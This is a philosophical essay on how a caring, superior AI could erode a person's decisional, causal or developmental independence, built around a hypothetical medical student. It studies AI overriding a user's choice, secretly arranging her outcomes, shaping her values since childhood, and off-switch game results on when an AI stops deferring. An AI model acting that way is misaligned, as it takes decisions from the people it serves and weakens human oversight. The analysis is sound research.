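# Preserving human autonomy and independence in relations with advanced AI

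## What independence from an AI means: choice, consequence and growth

A person is autonomous when she governs her life by her own values and reasons. An AI can damage her autonomy by deceiving her or by serving someone else's interests at her expense. A less familiar problem arises with an AI that does neither, is far more capable than she is, cares about her, and is usually right about what would do her good. It could still help her so much, know her so well or shape her so early that her life was no longer her own.

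Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, distinguish two problems. The better-known "getting started" problem is how to give a powerful AI good goals. The "destination" problem is what remains if that succeeds. People who entrust themselves to wise machines may give up their autonomy, and the machines might restrict them so skilfully that nobody notices. Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". The concern also appears in intergovernmental work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, alongside its effects on labour markets.

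### The medical student and the violins

A hypothetical third-year medical student is deciding whether to leave and build violins. She has spent her summers in a workshop and is good with her hands, but nobody knows yet whether she is good enough to make a living at it. An AI that has talked with her since childhood cares how her life goes, and it can forecast her life as a doctor or a violin maker better than she can. How it uses those forecasts matters, and there are three versions of the story.

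Suppose first that the AI expects her to regret leaving, and that it runs the university's records. She files her withdrawal and the AI refuses to process it. She has lost her decisional independence, because the AI has settled a choice that was hers to make. She keeps the rest. Her love of violins came from her grandfather's fiddle and those summers in the workshop, and the AI had no hand in it. Her life also still depends on what she does: if she works she will pass her exams, if she sulks she will fail them, and nobody will step in. (One could object that the refusal cuts the tie between her choice and her career as well. It does, at that one point, but everything after it still hangs on her.)

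Now suppose the AI processes the form without comment and then starts helping her. It finds an anonymous buyer for her first, rather poor instruments and negotiates a lower rent on her workshop. Had she stayed in medicine, it would have helped as much with her exams and hospital posts. She made the decision, from tastes she had developed herself, but she has lost causal independence. Her choice still determines whether she makes instruments or treats patients, but how well she fares no longer depends on anything she does.

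A choice may still be hers even if its result was guaranteed, as cases devised by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggest. In these cases, as Greenspan describes them, a man acts on a decision made for his own reasons, but unknown to him, other causes would have produced the same effect anyway. Frankfurt was attacking the principle that a person is morally responsible only if he could have done otherwise, not writing about secret benefactors. But his cases show that who made a decision is a separate question from what depended on it.

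In the last version, the AI neither blocks nor arranges anything. The withdrawal goes through, and if the violins don't sell, she has to manage without the income. But the AI had concluded when she was nine that a craftswoman's life would suit her, and over ten years of conversation it led her to want one. It offered a recording at the right moment and responded a little more warmly when she talked about wood than when she talked about biology. She makes the decision and bears the consequences, but she lacks developmental independence because the AI's design, rather than her own experience and reflection, shaped her values and character.

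This division into decisional, causal and developmental independence organises what follows, but it is not standard in the literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Other philosophers treat autonomy as one idea with separable dimensions. Decisional independence is close to Feinberg's rights, and developmental independence is close to what the encyclopedia calls authenticity conditions, the requirements a desire must meet to count as one's own. Causal independence does not clearly fit any of these schemes. It also differs from freedom, which the encyclopedia describes as the ability to act without constraint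 and, on some views, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. The student with the secret benefactor is free in this sense, because nobody obstructs her and her desires have never been more effective.

### Autonomy: endorsing a desire and acquiring it

Most adults are autonomous in a basic sense, but few if any are ideally autonomous. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in some particular respect, like a smoker who runs her life well but cannot control her smoking. The hard part of a theory of autonomy is explaining what makes a desire the person's own.

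Frankfurt's answer depends on her attitude towards the desire now. People have desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and wish that the craving did not move him to act. In a passage from Frankfurt's 1971 paper, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, this unwilling addict can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. On this view, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt offered this as an account of free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that other writers then adopted it as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view, but later argued that autonomy requires only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire, not actual identification with it.

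The student whose tastes the AI formed is a problem for both views. If ten years of conversation could give her a love of violins, they could also give her wholehearted approval of that love and a habit of questioning it and coming away satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as thoroughly as her everyday desires, and that checking those judgements against still higher ones starts a regress.

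John Christman's response was to look at how she came by the desire. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes Christman as starting from Frankfurt and Dworkin and adding the history of a person's beliefs and desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman grants at once that no person is self-made, so a history free of influence cannot be the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions he proposed instead. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if

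- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- the reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

We could apply this test to the student by showing her the transcripts, which cover ten years of well-timed recordings and measured warmth. The desire fails if she would have objected to any of it at the time, but it may be hers if she doesn't mind and says her grandfather did much the same with his fiddle. Christman accepts that the test has some surprising results. In a note to the 1991 paper, he argues that for any process said to subvert autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way and is still governing herself. A student who had asked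 the AI to cultivate her tastes would presumably be governing herself as well.

The condition about inhibiting reflection matters most, and it fits hypnosis and brainwashing better than it fits this AI. Christman knew that conditioning could produce a whole life that is coherent but still manipulated. But an AI that forecasts well does not need to inhibit reflection. It could encourage her to reflect at every step, having already predicted where her reflection would end. The three conditions do not settle whether that would count against the AI.

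The division between the two kinds of account is also not clear-cut. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups Dworkin with Christman as "procedural" theorists and separates both from Frankfurt. Relational accounts of autonomy, which hold that relationships with others form and sustain the capacity for self-government, can be of either kind.

### Paternalism

People who love someone are prone to interfere with her freedom out of concern for her, as Fedock, Kühler and Rosenhagen observe in the *Introduction* to a collection on love and autonomy, and there is no reason to expect a caring AI to be different. Such interference is called paternalism. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party acts paternalistically towards another when the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because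 the first party believes it will do her good. An act can lack her consent even if she never refused it, since she may not know it is happening.

Refusing to process the withdrawal meets all of these conditions. The secret benefactor is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the AI interferes with anything. Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest, and two of his examples resemble the student's case. In one, a father who doesn't trust one of his children with money leaves her share to a sibling, to spend in her interests. In the other, a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. Both act for another's good without asking, but the father does not seem to limit his child's liberty, and Dworkin leaves it open whether the wife limits her husband's.

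The AI's secrecy may make its purchases paternalistic. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and the student could well claim a right to know who is buying her violins. If the AI told her everything and kept buying, that complaint would disappear, but her fortunes would depend on her no more than before. So an AI could avoid paternalism, on Dworkin's definition, and still take away her causal independence.

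The shaping of her tastes fits better under the broader definition of paternalism in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which includes interference with a person's decision-making as well as with her liberty. Even so, the shaping began when she was nine, and hardly anyone objects to paternalism towards small children.

Soft paternalism permits interference only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary. In the stock example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then. A softly paternalist AI might therefore hold the student's form for a day to check that she knows she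 will forfeit her place and isn't deciding after a week without sleep, but after that it would have to let the form through.

Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. The student is wrong about a fact if she believes that violin makers earn as much as surgeons. But only someone prepared to correct her values could say she is wrong to think a well-made instrument is worth a lifetime of low earnings.

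### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

An AI that wants her to stay in medicine can also influence her decision without making it for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells an example that distinguishes the main ways of doing this. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug he needs. She persuades him if she explains why he needs it until he is convinced, and coerces him if she forces him to take it. She manipulates him if she makes it clear that refusing would upset her, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, though he is still unconvinced.

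Coercion works through force or threats. Kiener's *Coercion* uses the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard threat, which puts the victim in a situation where he must hand over the money to avoid being killed. Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts", in Joseph Raz's word, the way they reach decisions or form preferences. A workable definition is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though philosophers have not agreed on one. Some define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits many cases but excludes open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone.

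The student's situation strains these categories because it can be unclear whether the AI is threatening her. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off, and Kiener explains that this needs a baseline, which could be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. Suppose the AI has paid her fees for years and announces that it will stop paying for anything if she leaves. That is a threat if the baseline is what she has come to expect, but it may only be the end of a gift if the baseline is what the AI owes her. The more an AI routinely does for someone, the more often this ambiguity will come up.

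The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, from the "global" manipulation of the free will literature, in which someone reprograms all or most of a victim's mental states by extraordinary means. It adds that few people have explored how the two connect. Ten years of friendly, well-aimed conversation with an AI falls between them, because each remark is ordinary but their combined effect might not be.

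### Five positions on what the AI owes her

There are five main views on what the AI should do. One is that it should act on her extrapolated preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer, even where that differs from what she says today. Defenders of her right to decide hold that her decision is final once she understands the choice and makes it voluntarily, even if the AI can see that she will regret it. Others care most about her choices having real consequences, and want the AI to stay out of the parts of her life that are hers, so that she can fail there as well as succeed. Those who understand freedom as non-domination think an AI with unchecked power to stop her withdrawal already makes her unfree, however reliably it refrains from using that power. On the relational view, nobody forms values or learns to decide alone, so an AI may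 play a part in her growing up, provided it leaves her better able to judge for herself, including judging the AI's own advice.

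## Giving people what they would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes a person's decision from what he calls the person's volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a valid sense he wants box B, since he only wanted A for the diamond. Giving him box A because he asked for it wouldn't help him.

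The medical student could be in Fred's position. If she is leaving medicine because she believes that violin makers earn as much as surgeons, an AI that cared about her would not treat the withdrawal form as settling what she wants. If a simple factual mistake like this matters, it should also matter that she is wrong about how she will feel at forty, or that another week's thought would have changed her mind. She chooses at one moment, and her later selves have to live with the choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalises this concern by scoring a course of events by how much the person, judging from the preferences she ends up with, would have preferred some readily available revision of it. An AI that never refused her anything could still score badly on this measure.

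Supporters of this view can also respond to the charge of paternalism. They can say that the AI applies the person's own standard, corrected for errors, rather than its own or society's idea of a good life.

But knowing what someone would want does not settle what to do. Yudkowsky lists six things a helper could do for Fred, including opening the boxes to let him look, handing him B, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Opening the boxes preserves Fred's decisional independence, unlike handing him B. A helper who always moved the diamond to whichever box Fred picked would take away his causal independence.

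### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked what goal to give a superintelligence, so his proposal concerns humanity as a whole. The AI would start from models of actual people's minds and work out what those people would want if they were changed in four ways.

- *If they knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after a further week's thought, prefer a neater method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
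- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- *If they had grown up farther together.* The AI models people as they influence one another, not as each would turn out alone in a padded cell.

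The AI then acts only where the results are predictable and people's extrapolated wishes support each other. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The procedure should count only the desires that people would want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace itself if they would want that.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree after an explanation, at medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Telling the student what violin makers earn is a short-distance correction, while telling her that a wiser version of herself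 would have loved kidney medicine is at least medium distance.

He saw the danger that such an AI would take over people's lives, and describes several protections. The AI should be slow to act on "do this" and quick to heed "stop", especially when the advice comes from a very distant version of ourselves. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that wouldn't justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When humanity's later decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. It should choose a few background rules that people can understand rather than optimise the details of each life. He compares its role to "emergency first aid", after which people do their own work. He would even prefer that it not argue with people or show them its reasoning,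 since they might consult it instead of developing their own philosophies. Before anything irrevocable happens, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no.

Most of these protections are weaker than they look, because Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and reclassified the rules about caution, like the background rules, as guesses about what people would choose once the procedure was running. He also refused to include a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, although he expected humanity to add such a bill. Each person's independence therefore depends on a forecast that a suitably improved humanity would want to protect it. When a libertarian questioner pressed him on this, he conceded that the majority might win. He chose not to extrapolate each person separately and give each her own wish because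 he thought a collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.

He is much stricter about what friends may do to each other. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", a human friend should stop there, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of meddling. He does not apply this rule to a genie that grants wishes. He thinks a genie would not have helped Fred by explaining why his wish was fatal and then granting it. The case for extending extrapolation to an AI depends heavily on this difference between friends and genies. An AI that forecast well and had no urge to meddle could override Fred's refusal if those faults are the only reason his friend must respect it, but not if the reason is that the life is Fred's.

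Other critics doubt that the extrapolation has an endpoint to find. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a forerunner of its own, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) considers the proposal the purest form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and doubts that this idea is useful. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions the assumption that an idealised state represents people's values better than the messy preferences they express. *Position* (2026) is more sympathetic and accepts an idealised target, but would not let even extrapolated wishes override honesty. An AI built on its plan would not deceive people even if idealised humanity would approve of the deception as benevolent, whereas Yudkowsky's AI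 would.

A more modest method is to let the person do the reflecting. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model talks with users and helps them turn half-formed values into stated preferences before an AI acts on them. The student would then work out her informed wishes herself, though only those she could reach through conversation.

### An AI that loves people

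Extrapolation might also be impossible. Prinzing points out in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that the AI would have to model how each of some eight billion people would learn, mature and affect the others, remove the inconsistencies, and check a draft against the actual person. It would have no examples to learn from, because nobody has seen an extrapolated volition. He also expects people's extrapolated volitions to agree on little beyond basic needs. Religious fundamentalists and militant atheists, for example, would probably still disagree about politics and morals after any amount of idealising, and the AI could then do nothing on those subjects.

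Prinzing proposes giving the AI the goal of loving humanity, and of loving everyone equally. He means the love found between close friends and family, which involves care, trust, honesty and respect, together with compassion for people in distress. The AI could study real examples of such love. In the psychological research he relies on, people find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but is not invested in her well-being for her own sake.

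Loving someone can mean refusing what they ask for. In one of Prinzing's examples, Abe loves Bea and would like to give her the house by the sea that she wants, but he won't if he thinks it would be bad for her. A loving AI might refuse the student's withdrawal for the same reason. Prinzing offers two grounds for thinking that it would usually avoid overriding the student. One is that autonomy is an important part of well-being, so anyone who cares about her well-being will be reluctant to impose on her. The other is that love comes with constraints on how we treat people. For example, nobody who killed a healthy man for his organs could plausibly claim to have loved him.

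The first ground is weaker because autonomy is only one part of well-being, and enough of the other parts could outweigh it. A constraint against overriding the student's choices would protect her better, but it is harder to justify than a constraint against killing, since loving parents constantly override their children. Prinzing says that a father who wants his daughter to flourish may take an active role or step back and let her struggle, depending on what he believes flourishing requires. Similarly, whether an AI gives the student room to fail would depend on its theory of what is good for her.

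### Learning what she wants from what she does

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants the AI to learn people's preferences from what they say and do. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) summarises his proposal as an AI that pursues our objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, so it always has a reason to seek guidance before acting. Russell understands those objectives as preferences over complete future lives. He draws on a result from economics showing that a person whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if she were maximising a single quantity, her utility. The AI tries to work out that quantity and help her increase it.

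This seems to give the student considerable independence without a special rule. Her summers in the workshop and the form are both evidence about what she values. An AI unsure whether she would be happier making violins should ask her, because she knows things it does not.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out how strong this reason to ask is. In the game, a robot is considering an act whose value to a person is U. The robot does not know U but has beliefs about it. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

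A robot that does not consult her can do no better than act if the expected value of U is positive and do nothing otherwise, which gives it max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and she judges correctly, the act goes ahead exactly when U is positive. That is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from letting her decide is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act might be good for her and might be bad.

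Asking the student adds less expected value as the AI learns more about her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing her from medical school would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the AI does this without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it asks, and she knows which case she is in, she will agree only in the good case, so the expected value is 6, a gain of 4. If ten years of conversation have raised the probability of the good case to 0.99, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the gain is only 0.1.

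So far asking is still better, because she never makes a mistake. If she instead errs 5% of the time, in either direction, asking at 0.99 is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10, or about 9.4, while acting alone is worth 9.8.

| Probability that the act is good for her | AI acts alone | AI asks, she never errs | AI asks, she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
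| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the AI puts the probability at p (more than one half) and she errs at rate e, asking is worth 10(p − e) and acting alone is worth 10(2p − 1). Asking is therefore better only when 1 − p is greater than e, that is, when the AI is more likely to be wrong than she is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) sets up a similar version of the game, in which the person acts rationally with a fixed probability.

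The AI in this example acts entirely in the student's interest, and it stops deferring to her because it has come to understand her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case where a robot is certain of a person's utility, U, it should defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If an AI could forecast careers far better than students can, it would likewise have less reason to defer to the student.

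She may make more mistakes in some decisions than in others, though. In the version of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for fallible people, a person is less likely to err when more is at stake. That would favour asking her about careers, if people do choose careers more carefully than lunches. But they may not choose careers better, because most people have had far more practice choosing lunch.

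In the same analysis, deliberately making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it easier to correct but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. The original model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide. An AI that has talked with a person since that person's childhood has many such sources. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

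*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots over many decisions. One follows every order, and the other uses a person's orders to estimate her preferences and then does whatever is best according to that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the best estimating robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and equally well only if she is perfectly rational. In simulations, the estimating robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

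But if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, it obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with the obedient one. Irrelevant features in the model make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. The warning applies to the student if the AI's model leaves out how much she cares about making the decision herself.

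### When deciding matters more than deciding correctly

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked a similar question about authority in general. Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that Raz asked why anyone should let another person decide for her, and answered that she may then be more likely to do what she ought to do anyway. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls this the service conception. An authority serves a person by helping her act on reasons that would apply to her even without its instructions. It is legitimate only if she would follow those reasons better by intending to be guided by it than by not doing so.

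A pharmacist who sets a dose easily passes this test. A good enough AI would also pass it over much of the student's life, and would then be an authority in Raz's sense, which takes over her decision rather than giving her advice to weigh.

His second condition, however, is that authority extends only to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Hardly anyone loses much by letting a pharmacist choose the dose, but a woman who lets an excellent matchmaker choose her husband may end up with a better one and still lose something that mattered more. Deciding whether to leave medicine to make violins seems more like choosing a husband than choosing a dose.

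The condition doesn't say which matters these are, and if the AI decides which ones count, the student has already lost an important decision. A defender of informed wishes can reply that this should depend on her own wishes, including whether she would still want to make the choice herself if she had full information about her chances. Plenty of people would, even if it left them somewhat worse off. Yudkowsky's procedure can accommodate this because its result depends partly on which desires a person wants counted. He also allows that it might predict that people do not want a machine to predict them, in which case it should fail harmlessly.

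The off-switch calculation can include this wish. Suppose making the decision herself is worth d to the student, whatever the outcome. At a probability of 0.99, asking is worth 9.4 + d and acting is worth 9.8, so the AI should ask if d is more than 0.4. Even if the AI were certain that the act was good for her, it should still ask if d is more than 0.5. So deference need not disappear as the AI's understanding grows. But the d required rises with the stakes. If the act were worth 100 instead of 10, d would have to exceed 5. The student therefore keeps her large decisions only if the value of making them herself grows with their size. That seems right for a career and less so for emergency surgery.

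### Whether her choice is only a means

Wright thinks this approach misunderstands what a choice is. A patient might decline a medical treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. An AI that satisfies preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. An AI built on Kant's idea of autonomy would assume that she wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but not that she has willed the treatment. It would first respect her refusal, then help her with the fear. The preference-satisfying AI would also help with the fear, but only so that she took the treatment without protest, which Wright thinks treats her rational agency merely as a means.

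Wright claims that the economic picture can explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct, but the robots in the off-switch papers already allow for people who choose against their own preferences. This does not help Russell much, because those models treat such choices as noise around what the person really wants. An AI that understood her fear better would therefore give her refusal less weight.

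One reply is that people also have preferences about how others treat them. If the patient strongly prefers not to be manipulated, an AI that serves her preferences will not manipulate her. Wright anticipates this and answers that such an AI would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A defender may ask what difference that makes if both AIs leave her alone and offer to help with her fear.

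The two views differ when the preference is weak. A preference has a limited weight, like d in the calculation above, so a sufficiently valuable treatment can outweigh it. On Wright's account, the AI does not weigh respect for a patient's will against her health. This respect would also protect a patient who had stopped minding manipulation, perhaps because years with an AI had changed what she minded. But the preference view has the advantage of distinguishing frightened patients who would want someone to hold them to the treatment from those who would be appalled, while an AI that looks only at the refusal treats them alike. Asking patients beforehand would remove much of the disagreement, since a Kantian could accept a patient's own instruction to ignore her panic, but the views would still differ where nobody had asked.

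### Options that people cannot conceive

Everything so far assumes that the person could understand her options if someone explained them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what happens if she could not understand them. If a superintelligent AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, it would have options that we could not have imagined. Nobody can give examples of those options, so he writes fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants.

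In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from the others but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that ants would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster.

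The Council is doing to ants roughly what Yudkowsky's AI would do to us. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand such options would have to be different from actual ants. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be applying its own view of what is good for them.

Conitzer also considers whether AI might surpass us but leave us close enough to weigh in on decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He thinks it unlikely that humans are already near the limit of intelligence, and more plausible that language and culture will keep extending what we can understand. But he sees no reason to be confident of that, since we still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. This reply is probably enough for the student, because she knows what doctors and violin makers do,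 and an AI could explain most of what it knows about either life.

Where explanation fails, Yudkowsky's distinction between "stop" and "do this" offers some help. For the ants, it would rule out the spaceships, which no ant has asked for, but it might allow the antifungal, since ants avoid dying whatever they know about fungi. However, they would miss every benefit they could not have recognised as one, which could be most of what a superior mind has to offer creatures in their position. Conitzer accepts that we might settle for this. He also suggests that we would be more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence if there are facts about right and wrong for it to discover. But an AI guided by those facts would be doing what is right, and would give weight to what the student would have wanted only as far as the facts required.

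## Treating the person's own decision as final

An AI that acts on what the student would want if she knew more may refuse to let her withdraw once it is confident enough that she would want to stay. Anti-paternalists think the AI may warn her that she will regret leaving, but must let her withdraw if her decision is informed and voluntary.

Mill's *On Liberty* gives the classic statement of this view, that power may be used over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) calls this almost axiomatic in bioethics. But anti-paternalists disagree about what supports it, and the disagreement matters more when whoever is tempted to interfere really does know better.

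### Why the decision should be hers

Mill's most familiar reason for treating a person's own decision as final is that people usually know their own good best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on AI and liberalism, quotes his argument that each person can know his own circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders rely on "general presumptions" that may be wrong or may not fit him. The argument was a good one against Victorian magistrates, but it is weak against an AI that knows the student as well as this one does.

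Mill also thought that choosing makes people better at choosing. He compared the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. As Cosmos Institute points out, this argument holds even when an AI knows more than a person does, because the AI's forecasts do not exercise her judgement. But the argument does not justify leaving any particular decision to her. An AI could leave her thousands of decisions to practise on and still block the one it thought ruinous, much as a driving instructor with dual controls lets the learner drive but brakes to prevent a crash.

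Feinberg based his opposition to paternalism on personal sovereignty, which he compared to the sovereignty of states. A country has no right to set its neighbour's taxes just because it has better economists. Similarly, a person has a right to decide matters that chiefly concern herself, even if she decides badly, and for Feinberg this right takes precedence over her own good.

Two other philosophers, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, object to the paternalist's attitude. In a passage quoted in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012), Shiffrin says that behaviour can be paternalist if its motive is simply that the paternalist knows better about something the other person has authority to do herself. Quong says the paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's ability to decide well in her own interests, and so fails to treat her as an equal who can form and pursue her own plans.

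A correct low opinion is less clearly an insult. If the AI forecasts better than every human, it hardly slights the student by believing that it forecasts better than she does. Shiffrin and Quong can reply that the insult lies in treating this superiority as a licence to run the student's life. She may resent that even if she grants that the AI is the better forecaster, as she would grant that her accountant is better at tax. This reply seems right, but it depends on the decision having been hers in the first place.

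Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, argues that some decisions are a person's own because she has the standing to demand that others leave them to her. Parents wrong a grown-up daughter if they keep managing her diet, even if the diet is excellent, because they ignore a demand she is entitled to make.

Only Mill's first argument depends on who knows more, so a well-informed AI weakens only that one. The others may still need more support than their defenders have given them. Groll admits that he can't fully explain why, when someone is about to choose badly and only her own well-being is at stake, her capacity to choose well makes it wrong to stop her. One answer, which he traces to Mill, Rawls and Raz among others, is that people do better overall under a practice of letting adults decide. But an AI might one day show that they no longer do. Feinberg and Darwall reject that kind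 of answer. Nothing an AI could discover would undermine their view, but they have little to say to someone who doubts that people have the authority to decide for themselves.

### Two patients who refuse the same operation

Groll asks what it means to treat someone's will as decisive and compares two hospital patients who each need a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands that the operation carries small risks and large benefits, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth it. Carl refuses too, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make medical decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. Suppose each man goes without the tube because he refused it.

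Carl's refusal is one factor in working out what is good for him. Forcing surgery on him might be traumatic enough to do more harm than good. Groll also thinks it may be part of Carl's good to shape his own life as far as he can. If these considerations outweigh all the rest, Carl's will is "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means that his refusal settles the matter even if his doctor can show that it does him no good.

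Groll illustrates this by comparing demands with claims of fact. It makes no sense to say, "I know that what you claim is false, but your claiming it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to say, "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it."

Groll then changes Bob's case. This time the doctor weighs Bob's refusal as one component of his good, concludes that it makes surgery the worse option for him, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for because he asked for it, but he can still object that the decision was never hers to make. Groll therefore counts an act as paternalistic if it is done for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive.

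The off-switch calculation treats the student as this doctor treats Bob. Even when the AI defers to her wish to decide for herself, it does so only because the value she puts on deciding outweighs the expected loss.

The difference affects what she can rely on, even if the form goes through either way. If the AI treats her will as substantially decisive, she keeps the decision only while its estimates favour letting her have it. She does not need to know those estimates if her will is structurally decisive, because the decision is hers whatever they are.

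Groll's definition also helps classify secret benefactors. In one of his examples, Sabina pays down her friend Ernest's debts without telling him. She isn't acting against his will, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, but he would be very upset to find out. Groll thinks she is clearly acting paternalistically, and the same would be true of an AI that secretly bought the student's instruments for her own good.

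The right to decide has limits. Bob can refuse an operation, but he can't necessarily insist on one, since a doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with Bob's welfare. Likewise, the AI may decline to negotiate the student's rent because it is busy with other people, but not because it thinks she would be better off in medicine.

The AI also doesn't have to wait for the student's orders before it does anything for her. Groll imagines two company owners, Eleanor and Zella, who each remove trans fats from the staff canteen for their employees' sake. Eleanor's employees all oppose this, though they have no very good reasons. Zella's employees petitioned for it, and she agreed that it would be good for them. Neither owner treats her employees' will as final, but only Eleanor seems to wrong her employees. Groll suggests that this is because Eleanor thinks their judgement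 is unsound and uses her own to correct it. By this standard, an AI may help with the student's plans because it agrees with them. But it acts wrongly if it makes her win its agreement before it will process her form, even if she always wins it.

### Love as sharing someone's ends

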